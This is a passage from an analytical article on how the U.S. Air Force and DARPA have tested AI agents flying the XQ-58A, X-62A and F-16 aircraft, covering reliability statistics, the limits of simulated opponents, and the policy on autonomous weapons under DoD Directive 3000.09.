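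King's mention of safety guardrails on the July flight may mean that the team deliberately triggered some of them. Those in the autonomy software would have been the easiest to trigger. If the team did this, how often the guardrails tripped and how much altitude the aircraft lost each time would be more informative about reliability than the flight's three-hour duration.

### The reply from the test community

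Early flights exist to find faults while the consequences are small. Nobody flew the Valkyrie to measure a failure rate, so nobody should quote the two flights as evidence of reliability. After the August flight, King quoted Bowers on the lessons the team had for future programmes. The National Academies describe the same division in ordinary Air Force practice. Developmental testing deals with safety of flight and engineering, and operational testing later checks whether the system can do its mission in realistic conditions. A two-flight experiment comes before most of that testing.

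Testers also have a way round the 300,000 hours, which is to bound the agent. If the agent breaks a limit a times an hour and the safeguards fail with probability q each time, the aircraft is lost at a rate of

a × q

A rate of one loss in 100,000 hours then requires, for example, an agent that breaks a limit at most once in 100 hours and safeguards that fail at most once in 1,000 occasions. In a demanding but feasible test programme, the team could show the first with 300 flight hours without a breach and the second by deliberately triggering the safeguards 3,000 times without a failure, mostly in hardware-in-the-loop tests. Each result would hold with 95% confidence, and both together with at least 90%.

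The multiplication is valid only if the agent and the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli also warn about this assumption, citing an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Testing can't easily rule out rare joint failures either. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely not reveal it. On the Valkyrie, the agent and both sets of trips shared the host flight computer's altitude reading.

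Engineers can reduce this problem by making the two parts as different as possible. The National Academies describe a design for self-driving cars from the chip maker NVIDIA, in which a neural network runs alongside rule-based software and an arbiter chooses between them. If each part fails with probability 10⁻ⁿ, engineers can claim a failure probability of 10⁻²ⁿ for the pair, but only after analyzing what could make both fail together. NVIDIA does not make that claim for two neural networks, because testing cannot capture their common failures. By this reasoning, a learned agent would be better paired with simple trips that have their own sensors than with a second learned agent.

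An assurance argument sets out such reasoning in full. It starts from a claim, such as "this agent may fly over this range, above this altitude, with no people below", and supports each part with evidence, which must include test results for the argument to be complete. For the Valkyrie, the argument could include limits on the agent's commands, deliberately provoked trips, a practised handover to the remote pilot and flight over empty sea. None of these requires the agent to be reliable, so the flights could be reasonable even though nobody knew its failure rate. The committee adopted a definition by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, under which a system is "assured" when the responsible authorities have enough justified confidence in it to allow its use in specified contexts.

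The argument depends on the "specified contexts". It could no longer rely on the empty sea if the same agent flew over a town, and speed and altitude trips would no longer cover the main danger if a crewed fighter were 300 metres away.

Staged exposure extends the permitted uses step by step. The National Academies expect good performance on low-risk tasks to build users' confidence for riskier ones. It surely does build confidence, but it is weak statistical evidence about the riskier tasks, since hours of navigation without a failure do not measure the failure rate in a dogfight. Staging is better justified as a way to limit losses. After 300 hours without a failure, a team can move to a stage in which one failure in 100 hours would be tolerable, and it should count the hours of that stage from zero.

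In 2023 the Air Force had no settled way to build such arguments for learned systems. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found no "standard and repeatable process" for testing AI and called current practice largely ad hoc. Blatt (2023) announced its publication in *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* on 7 September, 16 days after the second Valkyrie flight. The committee welcomed the new post of chief of AI test and operations, which Colonel Hamilton held, but judged that the post lacked the authority to make the necessary changes.

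The committee also found that the service's work on testing AI had concentrated on images and language and did not yet fully address whole systems. The Valkyrie project was a partial exception because its hazard analysis covered the aircraft, the agent and the people together. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office asked the committee how much testing a learning system needs, but the committee gave no number in its report. Industry bodies were then drafting documents on AI in safety functions and on approving aircraft products that contain AI. In a January 2025 summary of its research for the Defense Department, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) still listed developing methods to evaluate AI-enabled weapons among its aims.

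## Simulated opponents, live sensors and weapons

On the August 2023 flight, the Valkyrie was real, but its opponents, mission systems and weapons were simulated. Militaries call an opponent live if a person flies it in a real aircraft, virtual if a person flies it in a simulator, and constructive if a computer controls it. Constructive opponents suit an early test because they cannot collide with anyone and can repeat the same attack exactly. However, testing against them leaves out most of the problems the agent would face in a war.

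### What the simulation removed

A computer that generates an opponent has the opponent's exact position. It can send that position straight to the agent or first pass it through a radar model that adds errors and sometimes loses the target. King mentions simulated mission systems, so AACO may have used such a model, but nobody has described one.

A radar in an aircraft's nose covers only a cone of sky ahead of it. Once an opponent leaves the cone, the agent has only the opponent's last known position and velocity. If the agent assumes the opponent is still flying straight when it is in a 5 g turn, the error is 96 metres after two seconds and about 600 metres after five, by the formula used earlier for an F-15E turning towards the Valkyrie's path. An agent trained only on continuous data has never had to act on such an estimate.

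The agent also has to identify the aircraft it detects. King mentions only opponents, so the agent probably never had to tell an enemy from an airliner or a friendly fighter. If 50 of 1,000 aircraft in an area are hostile, an identification system that flags 99% of the hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 50 hostile aircraft and 48 harmless ones. Nearly half of its warnings would be false, even though both error rates look low.

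An enemy would try to make detection harder. A radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance R, because the signal spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. A jammer on the target transmits noise in one direction only, so its signal weakens with the square of the distance:

jamming / echo ∝ R²

If the jamming and the echo are equally strong at 40 km, the jamming is four times as strong as the echo at 80 km. The radar may then find the target only at close range, which leaves the agent less time to choose a good position.

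Deception is harder to simulate than jamming because it depends on an opponent who studies the agent. A pilot who has fought the same agent several times might find a feint that it always responds to badly. A constructive opponent with fixed tactics can use only the tricks its programmers thought of.

An enemy would also attack the radio link to the remote pilot, which nobody tried to break at Eglin. An aircraft that loses its link can return to base, circle or continue with its last orders. Returning to base limits the danger to bystanders, but it also lets an enemy defeat the aircraft with a jammer alone.

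Rules of engagement set out when a crew may use force. Software can check some of these rules, such as a ban on firing across a border, by measurement. Others require judgement, such as whether an approaching aircraft has hostile intent. The published accounts of the August flight do not mention any such rules or state whether a person approved the simulated shots.

Simulated weapons also add no weight to the aircraft. A real medium-range air-to-air missile weighs about 160 kg, or 6% of the Valkyrie's maximum launch weight, so releasing one changes how the aircraft climbs and turns. The simulator calculates whether a simulated missile hits. If its model overestimates the missile's range, an agent can learn to fire too early and still be credited with a kill.

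### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023, a month after the second Valkyrie flight, the X-62A flew against a live opponent, a crewed F-16. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* places the fights at or near the end of ACE's 21 flights, which started in December 2022. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (536 m/s).

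According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to use the agent's disengage switch during the dogfights. A speaker in a DARPA video said there were also no violations of the training rules meant to keep practice fights safe. This is good evidence that the agents could manoeuvre close to another aircraft without alarming experienced pilots. It is incomplete because neither source gives the number of fights or specifies whether the X-62A's automatic safety trips ever activated.

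The agent did not have to find its opponent. Lieutenant Colonel Hefron, ACE's manager, told The War Zone and other reporters that pods on the X-62A and the F-16 exchanged the aircraft's positions and movements over a data link. He stressed that this data was noisier than in a simulation, though Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, spoke of an aircraft that "receives perfect state data". The F-16 transmitted its position even when it was behind the X-62A, where a human pilot would have had to turn in his seat to look for it.

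Any comparison between agent and pilot would have to account for that advantage, but no comparison is possible because Valpiani declined to say who had won, citing national security. Unlike the Valkyrie's August flight, the fights included an opponent who could respond in ways that nobody had programmed.

### Infrared tracking in HAVE HEAT

In April 2026 a project called HAVE HEAT replaced the data link with a sensor. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared search and track system that detects an aircraft's heat. The pod tracked a live T-38 training jet and sent the data to an agent, which flew the X-62A into position for an intercept. The agent made 27 intercepts over eight flights. Lockheed Martin says integrating the agents and testing them on the ground took three months.

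An infrared sensor gives off no signal that could warn the target, and radar jamming does not affect it. But it cannot time an echo, so it measures direction much better than distance. One way to estimate the distance is to fly some distance b to the side and measure the change θ in the target's direction. For a stationary target and a small angle,

R ≈ b / θ

An error of δ in that angle produces a distance error of about R²δ / b. With a target 40 km away and an aircraft that has moved 2 km sideways, an angular error of 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees) makes the distance wrong by 800 metres, but shifts the target's estimated position sideways by only 40 metres. A moving target makes the problem harder, especially if it turns. Lockheed Martin has not explained how its agent obtained the T-38's distance.

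The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* says the agent spotted and tracked the target. According to Lockheed Martin, the pod does the tracking and the agent decides how to fly. Lockheed Martin's account is more likely to be right, since the company built both the pod and the agent.

If its agents were trained by machine learning, as the ones Lockheed Martin had built to evade missiles were, HAVE HEAT is the strongest public evidence that a learned agent can work with imperfect sensor data. The project still left out much of combat. The crew knew in advance which aircraft was the target, and the published accounts mention no decoys, jamming or other aircraft that the agent might have confused with the T-38. They also do not report how many attempts failed or how hard the T-38 manoeuvred. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts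 via live sensors* reports that a safety pilot was on board.

Range and identification may soon be easier to test. Kohler reports that the next stage of the X-62A's upgrade will add a PhantomStrike radar, more computing capacity and modern data links.

### An agent on a standard F-16

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, which limits how much flying any team can do. The Air Force and DARPA have therefore been modifying six standard F-16s under the VENOM programme. The modified jets began flying at Eglin in June 2026, and an agent first controlled one in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*.

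As with the Valkyrie flights, the 40th Flight Test Squadron is doing most of the early testing for VENOM, and Terry Wilson, who managed AACO, is now VENOM's deputy programme manager. The main difference is that VENOM has a pilot in the cockpit, who can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) says the kit automates the F-16's flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. This should make it easier to add agents to other F-16s, and leaves the pilot with a flight control system that the Air Force already trusts.

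The announcements do not describe what the agent did in July. They mention no opponent or weapon, so the first flights probably tested the connection between agent and aircraft, much as the Valkyrie's July flight had. DARPA plans to use the fleet for combat beyond visual range with several aircraft at once, in a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements.

| Test | Opponent | How the agent located it | Main gaps |
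|---|---|---|---|
| XQ-58A, August 2023 | Simulated | Data from a simulation | Real sensors, human opponents, real weapons |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Data link from the F-16 | Detection, identification, jamming, weapons |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Crewed T-38 | Infrared pod | Identification, jamming, deception, weapons |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | None reported | Not applicable | Any form of combat |

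None of these tests combined an uncrewed aircraft, a live opponent and a real sensor. The X-62A tests had better opponents and sensors than the Valkyrie tests, but the X-62A had people on board.

### Software in the aircraft meant for service

The first Collaborative Combat Aircraft will be versions of the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. The Air Force buys their "mission autonomy" software separately. It assigned Collins Aerospace to the YFQ-42A and Shield AI to the YFQ-44A.

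Such software can use rules written by experts, a trained network like the Valkyrie's agent, or both, for example rules to navigate and a network to manoeuvre against an opponent. The companies rarely make clear in their announcements which method they used.

Collins's software, Sidekick, first flew the YFQ-42A in February 2026. It controlled the aircraft for more than four hours, interpreting and carrying out commands from an operator on the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. Separate software handled automatic take-offs and landings on other flights. Rule-based software could do all of this, and nothing in the published descriptions indicates a trained network.

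Shield AI's Hivemind is more likely to contain learned parts. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, whose agent had won DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020, and Shield AI's own agents later flew on the X-62A. In February 2026 Hivemind flew the YFQ-44A. Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that the aircraft also ran Anduril's own software on the same flight. This mid-air switch tested whether the aircraft could accept software from different suppliers, but it does not show how either product makes decisions.

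Shield AI (2026) calls Hivemind an "AI pilot" and says that it completed every test objective and demonstrated "full mission autonomy" on the YFQ-44A, but the company does not list the objectives. A demonstration for the Navy in December 2025 is better documented. ASDNews reports that Hivemind flew two BQM-177A target drones, which defended patrol positions alongside a virtual F-18. The attackers were constructive, as on the Valkyrie flight more than two years earlier. ASDNews does not identify any part of the software as learned.

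The Valkyrie has since flown with crewed fighters in a test over the Gulf range. Mid Bay News describes it as an aircraft designed to operate "semi-autonomously" but mentions neither AACO nor a neural network, so there is no good reason to count the test as another flight by a learned agent.

Learned agents may therefore already fly parts of these aircraft's missions, but no public source confirms it. The Air Force hopes to field the first aircraft by 2030, with F-22 pilots being the first to control them from the air. According to The War Zone, the Air Force also expects people to keep authorising lethal attacks for the foreseeable future.

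### What American policy requires before a weapon can choose its targets

The main policy is U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in 2012 and, as far as public records show, last revised it on 25 January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected.

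These definitions depend on who chooses the target, not on who flies the aircraft. If a neural network flies a drone into position and an F-22 pilot then selects the target, the drone's missile is still part of a semi-autonomous weapon. A drone that picks its own target and fires is an autonomous weapon, even if it follows simple rules and uses no machine learning. Aerospace companies use "semi-autonomous" more loosely, for an aircraft that flies itself under some human direction.

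The directive allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
- The weapon must go through realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt to it.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems are exempt.
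- The people who authorise or operate the weapon must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the requirement for human judgement means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not have to include approving each shot. A commander could therefore meet the requirement by sending an autonomous weapon into a defined area for a limited time. The service also notes that a system must be tested again if its operation changes, for example through machine learning. For a learned agent, this could apply after every retraining.

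The directive does not cover unarmed platforms. The Valkyrie carried only simulated weapons in August 2023, so the flight probably did not need the special review. The flight's success is therefore weak evidence about whether an armed version would pass it.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

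Congress may add its own requirements. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the bill, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

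That last requirement could be difficult for a learned system. Recording a network's inputs and outputs is easy, but its "logic" is a calculation with very many weights, which a reviewer cannot read as a chain of reasons. Engineers could avoid much of the problem by letting a network manoeuvre the aircraft while a person or a rule-based program selects the target.

### Trust in flying and authority to fire

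In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A as an agent flew it in pursuit of a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Kendall had seen enough to trust such an agent to decide whether to launch weapons, and that he considered it a security risk not to have the technology.

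Kendall's flight could justify more trust in the agent's flying, but it gave little reason to trust the agent with weapons, because the agent did not have to tell a hostile aircraft from a harmless one. Crashes and wrongful attacks have different causes, so a safety filter that can prevent a crash is no help in determining whether a target is lawful.

The two kinds of trust are hardest to separate when the radio link fails. If a person must approve every attack, an enemy can prevent attacks by jamming the link. If the drone may fire without approval, the main safeguard is its ability to identify targets, and jamming may also be degrading its sensors. A compromise is to let the drone attack only targets that a person selected before the link failed. The 2012 version of the directive required this limit for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms.

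### The arguments over speed

Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, argues for fielding learned agents quickly. He told The War Zone in 2024 that they can carry out a mission without a remote pilot, communications or GPS, and that an improvement to one can go to every aircraft in the fleet. He also claimed that his company's agent won 99.9% of its engagements.

The first argument is strong, since a drone that needs a constant link is of little use where an enemy can jam that link. The win rate is much weaker evidence, because Tseng did not describe the opponents or say whether the fights were simulated, and he has an obvious commercial interest. Copying one agent to every aircraft would also copy its weaknesses, so an enemy who found a reliable way to beat it could use it against the whole fleet until the agent was updated.

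Brigadier General Scott Cain, who commanded AFRL when the Valkyrie flew, made a similar argument. King quotes him as saying that AI will be critical to how quickly forces understand a situation and make decisions. To gain such speed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026. The project is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. By December, support for the command in Congress looked "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

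Some of the strongest warnings come from people who build or test these systems. In 2024 Valpiani said that there was no civil or military pathway for certifying learned agents in flight-critical systems. In July 2026, when he was a brigadier general and the DARPA manager responsible for VENOM, he still saw "many hard questions" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it. His programme is meant to fly agents and answer those questions, so he was not asking for a halt.

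An unsigned report on PureSource News quotes Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, as calling speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen" after the June memorandum.

The two sides disagree more about when to stop testing than about flying. Using a drone as a decoy or a forward sensor would give the Air Force experience with learned agents while a person keeps control of the weapons. An error could still destroy the aircraft or endanger others nearby, but it could not start an attack. The case for fielding drones quickly is much weaker if they choose their own targets, because none of the published flights tested whether an agent could identify targets while an enemy was trying to deceive it.

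The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.
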